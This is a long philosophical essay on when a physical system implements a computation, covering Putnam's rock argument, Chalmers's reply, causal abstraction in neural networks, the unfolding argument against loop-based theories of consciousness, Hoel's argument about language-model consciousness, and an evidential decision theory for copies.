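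A separate argument reaches a similar conclusion without a camera. Grouping together the states that lead to the same future replies, as with Bertha and the lookup table, reduces any two automata with the same behaviour to the same simpler automaton. It seems plausible that if the simpler automaton is enough to produce a system's behaviour, it also gives the system its mental properties. Chalmers concludes that functionalists who want to avoid behaviourism must either reject this principle or stop describing minds with automata whose states have no inner structure.

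### States with separate parts

Chalmers gives the states inner structure. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, and a rule for each item on the list determines its next value. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each item, and the regions must change as the rules specify for every combination of values.

A simple automaton has two parts, left and right, each of which can be 0 or 1. They swap values at every step, so 01 becomes 10 and then 01 again. The rock seems to implement this automaton if s₁ and s₃ map to 01 while s₂ and s₄ map to 10. But now the left half of the rock has to encode the left value and the right half the right value. The left half stands for 0 at noon, and the right half stands for 0 at 12:01. A rock with its left half as it was at noon and its right half as it was at 12:01 would therefore be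 in the state 00, which the automaton never leaves. There is no reason to expect such a rock to stay in a state that maps to 00.

The trick with the list of inputs no longer works easily either. If each part keeps only its own record, that record doesn't determine what the part should do next, because this depends on the other parts. Each part would need a record of all the parts at every previous step. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. For an automaton as complex as a brain, Chalmers calculates that the system would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

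That excludes such systems in practice but not in principle. Chalmers thinks even a universe-sized record keeper shouldn't count as implementing the automaton. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, or requiring the records to play a causal role, but he doesn't work out either condition. He also admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because an ordinary computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place, so no fixed region holds it.

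Chalmers allows that a rock implements something, since every system implements an automaton with a single state and most implement one with two. Shagrir thinks this is harmless because a laptop and a rock can still implement very different automata, just as mass is a real property even though everything on the table has some. He considers Chalmers's reply largely successful and says that anyone who still thinks rocks implement every automaton needs a new proof.

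But the AND and OR readings of Shagrir's device meet all of these conditions. Each covers every possible input and always pairs the same physical level with the same digit. Shagrir shows how to build larger machines from such parts, so that for any combinatorial state automaton, some physical system implements both it and a different automaton of comparable size. Chalmers accepts that one computer could run two AI programs and expects that it would then have two minds. In Shagrir's machines, however, the two automata share every wire and voltage. If one of them were enough for a mind, it would be hard to say whether the other produced a second mind or was only a second description of the voltages.

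### Whether unused possibilities matter

The most disputed step in Chalmers's reply is his appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton executing a particular program. Chalmers can accept this. He grants that Putnam's map reproduces what he calls a trace, the sequence of states in one run, but denies that a trace is enough for implementation.

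This seems right as an account of the word "implement", since a film of Ann sorting 4, 3, 2, 1 can't sort any other cards, but it is much less secure as an account of experience. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin, who thought that blocking a connection in a currently idle part of the system couldn't change or remove an experience. But blocking the connection does change what the system would do in other circumstances, and in Chalmers's account those possibilities are part of running the computation. Anyone who finds Maudlin's conclusion plausible has to accept either that a trace can be enough for experience, in which case rocks are a serious problem, or that experience depends on something other than computation.

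### The cost of the map

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a different kind of limit, that the mapping must be easy to compute. Suppose someone claims that the rock sorts 1,000 shuffled cards. To construct the mapping, they have to pair the rock's last state with the sorted row, which they can't write down without sorting the cards themselves. Constructing the mapping therefore includes all the sorting, which they could have done just as well without the rock. Bob's merge sort takes thousands of comparisons, but reading the result off his table takes only one look at each card.

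This condition captures much of what seems wrong with Putnam's construction, but a map for a particular run is quick to consult once someone has written it down. So the condition must either count the work that went into writing the map or require the map to be a single rule that covers many runs.

We should also distinguish how hard a map is to find from how hard it is to use. If a machine adds numbers in a secret code, a spy may never find out how to read its answers, while someone with the key can read them easily. It would be odd if the machine stopped adding when the last person who knew the key forgot it. The sensible measure is therefore how hard the best possible map is to use, whether or not anyone knows that map.

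A limit on the computation used to read an output works best for programs that take a lot of computation to run. For a program as simple as Ann's test for even numbers, reading the machine's display may take about as much computation as working out the answer. The limit also doesn't help with the foreign calculator or the voltage device, because reversing a sign and moving medium voltages from one group to the other both take almost no computation.

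Defenders of the output-correlation criterion could accept this limit without looking inside any machine, because they can apply the limit to a map of only inputs and outputs. They could also require a match for inputs that didn't occur, which they already need to do if they compare results over many inputs. These two conditions are enough to rule out a rock as a card sorter, because a rock doesn't sort the cards people give it.

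Chalmers's other conditions do go beyond outputs, because checking that every inner state leads to the right successor, or that each part of the state has its own region, requires looking at what happens between the input and the output. These conditions are meant to distinguish machines that behave alike, such as the box that prints 0 and the prime tester. The output-correlation criterion was never meant to distinguish them, so its defenders don't need these conditions to deal with rocks. They need them only if the difference between the box and the prime tester matters, and whether it matters is the question behind the standard objection about experience.

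### Matching neural networks to algorithms

Researchers who study neural networks face the same problem in practice. They can record and change any number inside a network, but they still have to decide what the numbers stand for.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop Chalmers's idea that the causal structure of a system must mirror the structure of the computation. Their condition compares two ways of getting to the same result. One can make a change inside the network, run it, and translate the final state into the terms of the algorithm. Or one can translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run that. The network implements the algorithm if the two always agree:

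τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the network, ω translates changes, and τ translates states. When the condition holds, the algorithm correctly predicts what the network does and what it would do if someone changed it.

Their example is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether the answers to those two checks are the same. For the inputs 0, 0, 1, 1, the first two checks both give "yes", so the final answer is "yes". Geiger and colleagues then describe a small neural network that implements the circuit. One of its units holds the first input minus the second, and another holds the second minus the first, with 0 in place of any negative number. The two units are equal exactly when the first two inputs match, so the map translates equal units to "yes".

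To test this map, we can give the network 0, 0, 1, 1 and then overwrite those two units with the values they would have had if the first two inputs had been 0 and 1. In the circuit, this corresponds to changing the first "yes" to "no", which changes the final answer to "no". The network's answer also changes to "no". A test of outputs alone wouldn't include this check, because setting the inner units to those values while the inputs stay at 0, 0, 1, 1 requires intervening inside the network.

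Geiger and colleagues also allow translations that divide a system into parts differently. Another of their circuits checks whether the first two inputs match and computes the final answer directly from all four. No part of it checks whether the last two match, but its answer for the first pair and its final answer together determine this. If we define a new variable for whether the last pair matches, the circuit translates exactly into the original one. However, fixing that variable at "yes" means rewiring the circuit so that its final answer copies its answer about the first pair. Geiger and colleagues recognize that someone has to decide which maps to allow, and they warn that loose rules could lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

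Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens if there are no such rules. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- one can put the possible inputs in a list, even if it is infinite
- no layer of the network loses any information about the input
- at every layer, some setting of the units leads to each possible output
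- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network already gives the right answers

The match holds for interventions like the one above, which replace inner values with those that other inputs would have produced. The theorem closely resembles Putnam's result for systems with the right behaviour, and the assumption that layers lose no information serves the same purpose as Chalmers's list of inputs. If a layer still contains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from it whatever inner value the algorithm is supposed to have.

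Sutter and colleagues also trained maps in experiments and scored each one by the share of interventions after which the network gave the same answer as the algorithm. One task was a version of the four-input circuit with lists of numbers in place of single digits. When the maps could only rotate or mirror the network's inner values (linear maps), the scores for two of the algorithms fell sharply in the third layer. With more flexible maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. Flexible maps also scored over 80 per cent on networks that still had random weights.

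A harder test used Pythia, a family of language models, on a sentence-completion task. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose between them. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible maps reached perfect scores on untrained models of every size.

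The theorem doesn't cover those untrained models, because it assumes that the network performs the task. A model with random weights hasn't learned to identify who receives a mango, so that ability must have come from training the map. Similarly, someone who uses a rock to sort a row of cards might sort the cards themselves while working out how to interpret the rock.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough without an assumption about how networks encode information. The definition that Geiger and colleagues propose therefore still stands, but it is incomplete. The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, whose scores roughly tracked the model's real performance in the language experiment. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, and other studies have found information that networks don't encode linearly. Sutter and colleagues admit they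 can't give a formal reason to prefer linear maps.

Geiger and colleagues think generalization and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. A good map should keep working in cases that nobody used to construct it. Putnam's map fails because a list that covers the rock from 12:00 to 12:03 doesn't predict anything about 12:04. One of the flexible maps failed in a similar way, scoring low when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training. But in their main experiments, flexible maps did well on new examples of the kind they were trained on, even when the network itself was untrained. So anyone who uses this test also has to decide how different the new cases should be.

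## A network with loops and a network without them that behave alike

Two circuits can give the same outputs and pass through matching inner states, yet differ in whether any part of them affects itself. Some scientific theories of consciousness treat this difference as decisive, although nobody could detect it from the circuits' outputs.

Ann's bedside lamp has one button, which turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. Inside is a single XOR gate, whose output is 1 only if its two inputs differ. At each tick of a clock, the gate receives the button's state (1 if Ann is pressing it) and the lamp's current state (1 if it is on). The gate's output becomes the lamp's new state and returns to the gate as an input at the next tick, so the loop stores one bit.

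Bob wants a lamp that behaves like Ann's for three ticks but has no loop, so he unrolls the memory into a row of three XOR gates. Gate 1 receives a 0 (because the lamp is initially off) and the first button reading. Gate 2 receives gate 1's output and the second reading, and gate 3 receives gate 2's output and the third reading. Each gate operates once, and signals travel only forwards.

He could also build a flatter circuit, with three counting units that each receive all three readings. Unit A gives 1 if Ann pressed at least once, B if she pressed at least twice, and C if she pressed three times. The lamp's final state is A − B + C.

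| Button readings | Ann's lamp after each tick | Bob's gates 1, 2, 3 | Counting units A, B, C | Lamp at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | off |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | on |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | on |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | off |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | on |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | off |
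| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | off |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | on |

All three designs leave the lamp in the same final state, whatever Ann presses. Bob's row of gates also reproduces the steps, because its outputs match the successive states of Ann's lamp. If someone flips the bit after the first tick, the final state changes in both designs. The counting units reproduce only the final state. Ann's lamp goes through different states for the readings 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, but the units show 1, 1, 0 both times, so no interpretation map could recover the lamp's states from them.

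Unrolling a network takes more hardware. A fourth tick needs a fourth gate, and a network of 100 units that runs for 1,000 steps becomes one of 100,000 units. An engineer could also find a physical difference between the two networks. If gate 1 in Bob's row jams at 0, the lamp ends up wrong only when Ann pressed at the first tick, whereas if the gate in Ann's lamp jams at 0, her lamp never comes on.

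### Why a loop might matter

A neural network is recurrent if it contains loops and feedforward if signals only go forwards. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) discuss two "causal structure theories", according to which consciousness depends on how a system's parts act on one another.

In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the brain's visual areas is unconscious, and someone looking at a picture becomes conscious of it when higher areas send feedback to the neurons that took part in that sweep. In experiments, feedback raised activity in an early visual area when people saw a figure, but not when they were under anaesthesia or when a second image shown straight afterwards kept them from seeing it.

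Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies consciousness with a quantity written φ (phi). Roughly, φ measures how much a system as a whole constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. A feedforward network has a φ of zero, however complicated its behaviour. Researchers can't calculate φ for a brain, but a practical stand-in for it is low in coma, higher in minimally conscious patients and highest in people who are awake.

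Under either theory, a match in steps would not be enough to guarantee the same experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a deep enough feedforward network can be algorithmically equivalent to a recurrent one, while their causal structures remain quite different. On one reading of Lamme's theory, consciousness needs the physical loop. One could attribute any difference in experience between the two ways of sorting cards to their different steps. That explanation isn't available for Bob's row of gates, which takes the same steps as a loop, but these theories would still distinguish the two.

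### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues think that such theories are either false or beyond the reach of science. Their argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which for consciousness means measurements based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the other way round.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment that relies on physical measurements can distinguish them, unless it measures brain activity or other inner workings.
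4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

Suppose that a recurrent network and its unfolded version both describe a sunset. A causal structure theorist can accept that the unfolded network is conscious, which refutes her theory, or she can deny it, but her only reason to deny it is the theory itself.

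"Report" here covers button presses and any other measure that reliably correlates with what people say they experience. The argument also applies to experiments that stimulate the brain with an electrode, because Doerig and colleagues count the stimulation as another input.

The second premise rests on theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Doerig and colleagues also give an example from Atari video games, where one team reached superhuman scores with feedforward networks and another later did so with recurrent ones. These networks didn't behave identically, so the example shows only that a network can do a demanding task without loops.

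They then imagine an operation like the one on Bertha's visual areas, in which surgeons replace the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends out the same signals. She still says that she enjoys the sound of the drizzle. No hearing test will support a theory that implies she has stopped hearing.

The argument also works in the opposite direction. Doerig and colleagues take a feedforward network, insert a looped device with a very high φ that transforms the signals passing through it, and add a feedforward stage that reverses the transformation. The outputs stay the same, but the designer can make φ as high as they want. With the right device, the network could report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it is experiencing the smell of ham.

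The findings about coma and sleep still have value. Feedforward networks usually need far more neurons than networks with loops to do the same job, and the skull limits how many neurons a brain can hold. Doerig and colleagues therefore expect φ to be a good *marker* of consciousness in humans, in whom efficient processing and waking life happen to go together.

They exempt functionalist theories such as global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In their feedforward model of a workspace, each layer copies its contents to the next and other processes can read from any layer, so the contents are still broadcast without a loop.

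But the theorems preserve only the mathematical function from inputs to outputs, while a workspace theory, like other forms of functionalism, requires inner states with particular roles. Bob's row of gates and the counting units are both feedforward circuits with the right outputs, but only the row keeps the inner states of Ann's lamp. A functionalist can accept the row as a faithful copy of the lamp's organization and reject the counting units. If reports are the only evidence, though, she has no more evidence for that verdict than the causal structure theorist has for hers.

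### Predictions and reports

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, turn this worry into a general result. They describe an experiment on consciousness as the comparison of two guesses about the same subject:

- The prediction, *pred*, comes from a theory applied to data about the subject's inner workings, such as a brain scan. It may pick out one experience or a range of them.
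- The inference, *inf*, comes from the experimenter's reading of the subject's reports or behaviour.

If *o* is all the data from a trial, the theory fails on that trial when

inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

that is, when the experience inferred from the report isn't among those the theory allows. A mismatch shows that the prediction or the inference is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Suppose a theory predicts that a subject with loops sees red and that one without them sees nothing. A subject with loops says "I see red", so the experimenter infers that it sees red, and the theory passes. The experimenter then substitutes a subject without loops that gives the same report. The inference is still "red", because it depends only on the report, but the prediction is now "nothing". The same inference can't match two incompatible predictions, so the inference and the prediction disagree in at least one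 of the two trials.

Kleiner and Hoel prove that, under two conditions, such a substitute exists for every possible report. The theory must never be limited to a single prediction, and the inner data must be free to vary while the reports stay fixed. Then either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. Turing machines and cellular automata could also serve as substitutes, so almost any theory that bases its predictions on inner workings is at risk, not only theories about loops.

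Tying a theory's predictions to subjects' reports would prevent substitutions from causing trouble, but it would also mean that no experiment could falsify the theory. A behaviourist might propose, for example, that a subject sees red if and only if it behaves as though it does. Suppose a report can be "red" or "green", and the data the theory uses can point to red or to green. If the reports and the data can vary separately, there are four conceivable combinations, and an experiment can find out which of them occur. If the prediction is instead taken from the report, only the two matching combinations are conceivable, so we know before the experiment that the prediction and the report will agree.

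Subjects' reports can't contradict an output-based criterion of experience either, if it holds that two processes with equal outputs have equal experiences. Its defenders therefore can't object that theories about hidden loops are untestable while presenting their own view as the scientific alternative.

Reports might constrain the inner data without fixing them completely. Neither condition covers this case, so Kleiner and Hoel's theorems don't apply to it.

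### Evidence from people

Most researchers study human beings to find out which brain processes go with which reports, then extend the result to other creatures and perhaps to machines. On this approach, part of the reason for trusting human reports is that human brains are similar, so an unfolded network's report that it sees red is not independent evidence and can't refute a theory.

Kleiner and Hoel object that under this restriction, if an octopus behaved as though it were in pain and a theory implied that it felt nothing, researchers would have to side with the theory. They also doubt that the restriction would work, because stimulation might change a human brain's inner data without changing the person's reports. The octopus objection is weaker than it looks, because one can give an animal's behaviour some weight, since its nervous system is related to ours, without giving the same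 weight to the behaviour of a machine designed to match our outputs.

The fourth premise of the unfolding argument is also open to doubt. Suppose two patients say after surgery that they felt nothing. One was unconscious throughout. The other was awake and in agony, but drugs paralysed her and prevented her from forming memories. An anaesthetist could still tell them apart from recordings of their brain activity, because she knows how such activity looks in people who can say what they feel. So physiology can be evidence about experience where reports fail. The blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) recounts a published defence of integrated information theory along these lines, which holds that we may fairly use what we know about human brains when comparing a human with a sealed box.

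This refutes the premise as it stands, but a weaker one may support almost the same conclusion. Whenever anaesthesia stops feedback in the brain, it also stops whatever the feedback was doing, such as holding a picture in mind long enough to talk about it. The recordings therefore support "loops matter" and "what the loops do matters" about equally. Separating the two hypotheses would require a brain that did the same things without loops. The anaesthetist could calibrate her recordings against patients who were able to say that they were in pain, but nobody can calibrate a theory of loops that way, because a brain without loops that did the same things would give the usual reports whether or not loops matter.

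Defenders of integrated information theory say they start from features that they take every experience to have, such as being unified, rather than from brain recordings. They then ask what a physical system would need to account for those features. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) opens with Descartes's argument that a thinker can be sure of being aware. Kleiner and Hoel answer that such a theory could do without experiments only if the features of experience led to exactly one theory. So far they don't, and critics have found other formulas for φ that fit the same starting points.

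### Whether the argument proves too much

Kleiner and Hoel answer the objection that a similar argument would refute all of physics. Heat theory links the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules, and one could imagine a gas with the wrong motion and the right thermometer reading. They reply that temperature affects the thermometer, so physicists can measure it without measuring the molecules. Their model of consciousness research has no such instrument, because the subject's physical state determines both the brain scan and the report, and experience can affect the data only through that state.

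This answer leaves physics intact, but it also shows how much the argument depends on assumptions. A dualist who thinks a non-physical experience helps cause the report would say that the report does respond to the experience, as a thermometer responds to temperature. She would also doubt that a system without the experience could keep giving the same reports.

The argument might also go too far by refuting every theory of consciousness worth having. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, sets out to prove that the substitutions don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that they do. For any function that a computer can calculate, he considers the shortest program that calculates it. Suppose a theory implies that a longer program for the same function is conscious.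 If it implies that the shortest program isn't, its predictions differ for two programs that give the same reports. If its predictions for the two are always the same, the details of the longer program don't affect them, and the theory depends only on inputs and outputs.

Hoel mentions different sorting methods as an example of such substitutions. His theorem would apply to a theory that attributed different experiences to merge sort and insertion sort, since at most one of them could be the shortest sorting program. The theory could still be true, because Kleiner and Hoel's definition allows a mismatch to mean that the reports are misleading about one of the programs.

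### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

Defenders of integrated information theory accept that feedforward systems can behave like conscious ones. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) constructs three small systems that behave alike and go through equivalent sequences of overall states, but have different causal structures. In the theory, Φ measures the richness of a system's whole structure of causes and effects, and φ measures whether the system holds together as one thing. The first system has a Φ of 21.01. The second has the same φ but a lower Φ, so according to the theory the two have different experiences.

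Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, a paper they revised in March 2025, apply the same method to an ordinary kind of computer. They take a small system of on-off units and a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out one after another. The computer simulates the small system with full functional equivalence. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarizes one such pair:

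| | Target system (PQRS) | Computer that simulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 4 | 117 |
| Behaviour | Changes state by its own wiring | The same, under the simulation's code |
| φ of the whole | Above zero | 0 |
| Causal structure | One rich structure | None for the whole, and trivial ones in small parts |

The four gates form a single entity, but the computer breaks up into fragments whose structures are unrelated to the system it is simulating. Findlay and colleagues also show that this doesn't depend on what the target does, because loading a program for a different target doesn't change the computer's wiring. They conclude that, according to the theory, a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even neuron by neuron, without having our experiences.

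According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very like ours counts as conscious in the same sense as we are. A silicon chip could therefore qualify if its physical units acted on one another as neurons do, but a processor that calculated the neurons' states one by one wouldn't.

Someone who doesn't accept integrated information theory can still check the functional equivalence by comparing the computer's decoded states with those of the four gates, and can use the formula for φ to confirm that it is zero. But the step from "φ is zero" to "there is no experience" depends entirely on the theory. Someone who thinks that the right computation is enough for a mind can accept every entry in the table and conclude that φ doesn't measure consciousness. The study shows what integrated information theory implies about computers, but it gives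 no separate evidence that the theory is true.

One reason for doubt is self-knowledge, which Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, identifies as a source of tension in the theory. Suppose a computer simulates every neuron in Bertha's brain. When someone asks the simulation whether it has a headache, it gives the same answer as Bertha, and its simulated neurons produce that answer in the same way hers do. If the simulation's answer is wrong, it seems to be wrong for the same reasons that hers is right. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, conclude that experience has no causal power in the theory, so we can't trust reports about it. But the theory's starting points come from such reports, so accepting the theory means rejecting its foundations.

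The theory's defenders would dispute the claim about causal power. *Only what exists can cause* argues that the computer as a whole isn't an entity of its own and therefore can't cause anything, so Bertha's answer and the simulation's have different sorts of cause. This makes the position consistent, but it doesn't explain how Bertha could tell which sort of cause her answer has, since she would say the same thing in either case.

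### From a lookup table to a language model

Hoel's 2025 paper uses substitution to argue that current language models aren't conscious. He considers a plain model such as the original GPT-4, which doesn't change after training. It receives a text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text.

His argument uses a chain of systems with the same outputs. A very wide feedforward network with only one layer between input and output can approximate the model as closely as one likes, and a lookup table can then replace that network. The lamp has a similar chain, from Bob's row of gates to the counting units to a table with eight rows.

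Hoel calls a theory trivial if its predictions can't come apart from inferences based on outputs. A lookup table, he argues, has almost nothing inside it for a theory to use, so any theory that calls the table conscious must be relying on its outputs and is trivial. Now take a theory that calls the language model conscious:

- If it also calls the table conscious, it is trivial.
- If it doesn't, it relies on some property that disappears along the chain, such as the number of layers. The outputs stay the same while the prediction changes, so the theory faces mismatches and is false.

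Hoel concludes that no informative theory could call the model conscious, and therefore that it isn't.

In the last step, he openly assumes that trivial theories are false, because otherwise no theory of consciousness would be scientifically informative. But there may be no such theory. Without the assumption, he has shown at most a limit on theories, namely that no testable one attributes consciousness to language models.

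The argument against a theory that distinguishes the model from the table has a further weakness. Hoel doesn't think the table is conscious, so on his own view the theory is right about the table, and the inference from the table's outputs is wrong. It is therefore strange to reject the theory on the grounds that the table talks like a conscious being and the theory implies that it isn't one.

Hoel could still make a more modest argument. The main reason to think a language model is conscious is what it writes. The table would produce the same text, so if the table feels nothing, the text is poor evidence of feeling. This argument seems right, but it only removes one reason to believe that the model has experiences. It gives no reason to deny that it does, and someone might have other reasons to believe it, based on the model's inner workings.

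Critics have attacked other premises. The blog post *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* objects that Hoel assumes two serious positions are false: illusionism, on which experience as people usually conceive of it is an illusion, and interactionist dualism, on which a non-physical mind affects the body. The objection from dualism is stronger, because dualism denies that physical states alone settle what a system reports. Illusionism does little to show that language models have experiences in the ordinary sense. A follow-up, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, objects that Hoel never defines consciousness. Julian rejects the last step of the argument, holding that a large enough lookup table must be conscious.

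Hoel also has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't show that humans aren't conscious. He doubts that anyone could define a person's complete input-output function, let alone build a static substitute for a person. His main answer is that people never stop learning. A static system always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't stand in for a system that changes with experience. A language model can use what a user told it earlier only because software feeds it the entire conversation again at each turn. Given the same conversation a year later, it would produce the same probabilities.

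By this definition, even Ann's lamp isn't static, because one press turns it on and the next turns it off. Hoel could reply that learning is only a necessary condition for consciousness, and he does say that attaching a small learning module to a language model wouldn't necessarily make it conscious. But if so little memory exempts a system from the argument, the argument will apply to few future systems. Hoel (2026) concedes in a footnote to *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* that adding a minimal form of learning during use would automatically invalidate the proof.

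Basing a theory of consciousness on learning also doesn't clearly avoid the original dilemma. To show that such a theory isn't trivial, Hoel describes two systems that behave identically, although one has changed internally in ways that don't yet affect its behaviour. The theory then makes different predictions about the two systems even though their reports agree, which is the same situation that was supposed to refute other theories. Hoel can answer that a later test might reveal the learning, whereas no test of outputs would ever distinguish an unfolded network from the original. That difference is real, but it depends on the internal change eventually affecting the outputs.

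### When the evidence is the same on both hypotheses

Hoel's 2026 paper gives two examples against output-based criteria that are simpler than unfolded brains. Researchers can make people see colours by stimulating their brains, but forcing a person's mouth to say "blue" wouldn't make anything look blue to them. And if a conversation with a computer appears on two monitors, a view that bases experience on outputs alone seems to imply that there are two subjects. Under the output-correlation criterion, plugging in the second monitor would also add an instance of the program, because each display correlates perfectly with it.

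These examples are persuasive because we already have some idea of where human experiences come from. We have much less evidence about the two networks. According to *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), the physical process that a causal structure theory holds responsible for consciousness need not correlate with any particular behaviour, so nobody can test the theory's predictions directly. To conclude from this that the networks do not differ in experience, a defender of output criteria must also assume that every real difference can show up in a report. The patient who was awake during surgery gives us a reason to doubt that assumption, because her pain was real at the time although nothing she did then or later revealed it.

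Her case differs from the networks' in that she would have screamed without the drugs. One could therefore require only that a difference in experience show up in *some* possible circumstances. The looped and loop-free networks would fail this weaker test as long as people only give them inputs and read their outputs. But the weaker requirement is still a view about what experience must be like rather than a finding about it, and a causal structure theorist rejects it.

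Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a loop-free copy of Bertha would feel nothing, and of 0.8 to the hypothesis that it would feel what she feels. The agent interviews the copy for a week. Both hypotheses predict the copy's answers equally well, so if *L* is the probability of those answers, Bayes's rule gives

0.2*L* / (0.2*L* + 0.8*L*) = 0.2

If a thousand such copies complain of toothache, an output-based count gives a thousand sufferers, while the agent's expected number is 800. The week of interviews hasn't narrowed this gap, and asking the copies more questions won't either.

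## Copies and predictors: using sameness of output to make decisions

An agent sometimes has to make a decision without a theory of experience. Dee, alone in a room with a button, needs to know what pressing it is evidence for, and perhaps she can work that out without first deciding which agents are instances of her. Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in *Naturalized induction*, the September 2017 post that contains the two button problems.

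Oesterheld adds a computation to every world the agent considers possible. The computation represents the agent but has no physical effect on anything. He calls it a logical zombie, a term he took from Benja Fallenstein, who introduced it for a somewhat different purpose. Dee then reasons as if she were certain to be the logical zombie and none of the physical agents. Every world has a logical zombie, so she never has to ask whether a world contains her. Oesterheld treats the logical zombie as a convenient fiction and doesn't claim that anyone is one.

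Because the logical zombie causes nothing, Dee can consider only what its output is evidence for. Oesterheld therefore calls the theory the l-zombie variant of evidential decision theory, or LZEDT. If *Z* is the logical zombie's output, Dee chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*w* | *Z* = *a*) × U(*w*)

where the sum covers every possible world *w*, and U(*w*) is how good that world is.

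In One Button Per Agent, let *c*₁ be how much more likely agent 1 is to press if the logical zombie's output is "press", and let *c*₂ be the same for agent 2. Pressing changes Dee's expectation by *c*₁ − 50*c*₂. If both agents always do what the logical zombie does, the change is −49, so she refrains. She would press only if *c*₂ were less than a fiftieth of *c*₁. She can decide without assigning a probability to being in one room or the other.

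The same calculation works for an agent 2 who always does the opposite, because *c*₂ is then −1. Dee doesn't have to decide whether agent 2 runs her algorithm with the labels swapped. Similarly, someone predicting what MacAskill's foreign calculator will display needs only the probability of each display given the true sum, whichever algorithm the calculator runs.

Worlds without agents don't affect the choice either. Suppose Dee gives a probability of 0.9 to worlds that contain only rocks. Nothing in them varies with the logical zombie's output, so they add the same amount to the value of both options. A world with ten agents who copy the logical zombie counts ten times as much as an equally likely world with one, if each agent's act has the same value. Oesterheld sees this as a version of the output-correlation criterion that needs no bridge.

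A causal agent can't use the method, because if she believed she was something with no physical influence, she would be indifferent between all her options. One could redefine causation so that the logical zombie "logically causes" the choices of its physical instances. Oesterheld's impression was that most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, favoured something like this at the time. But such a theory has to specify which physical choices the logical zombie causes, so it seems to need the bridge again.

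LZEDT may not entirely avoid the problem. Dee needs to know that a certain pattern of matter in room 2 tends to press when her algorithm outputs "press". She doesn't need to know what the pattern is, but she still has to get the probabilities from somewhere. When a reader asked how LZEDT differed from older theories, Oesterheld answered that it seemed easy to specify formally, given a solution to naturalized induction, even though LZEDT was meant to avoid having to solve that problem.

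### Disregarding one's own existence

An updateless agent responds in the way that would have looked best before it learned anything. In a problem called the counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks Dee for 10. On heads, it pays her 1,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Once Dee has seen tails, paying just loses her 10. An agent following LZEDT still pays, because before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 10 = 495.

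An ordinary evidential agent who could rewrite herself before the coin toss would also make herself someone who pays. But she would already know that she exists and would keep using that knowledge. LZEDT disregards even the knowledge that one exists, and this is the drawback that worries Oesterheld most.

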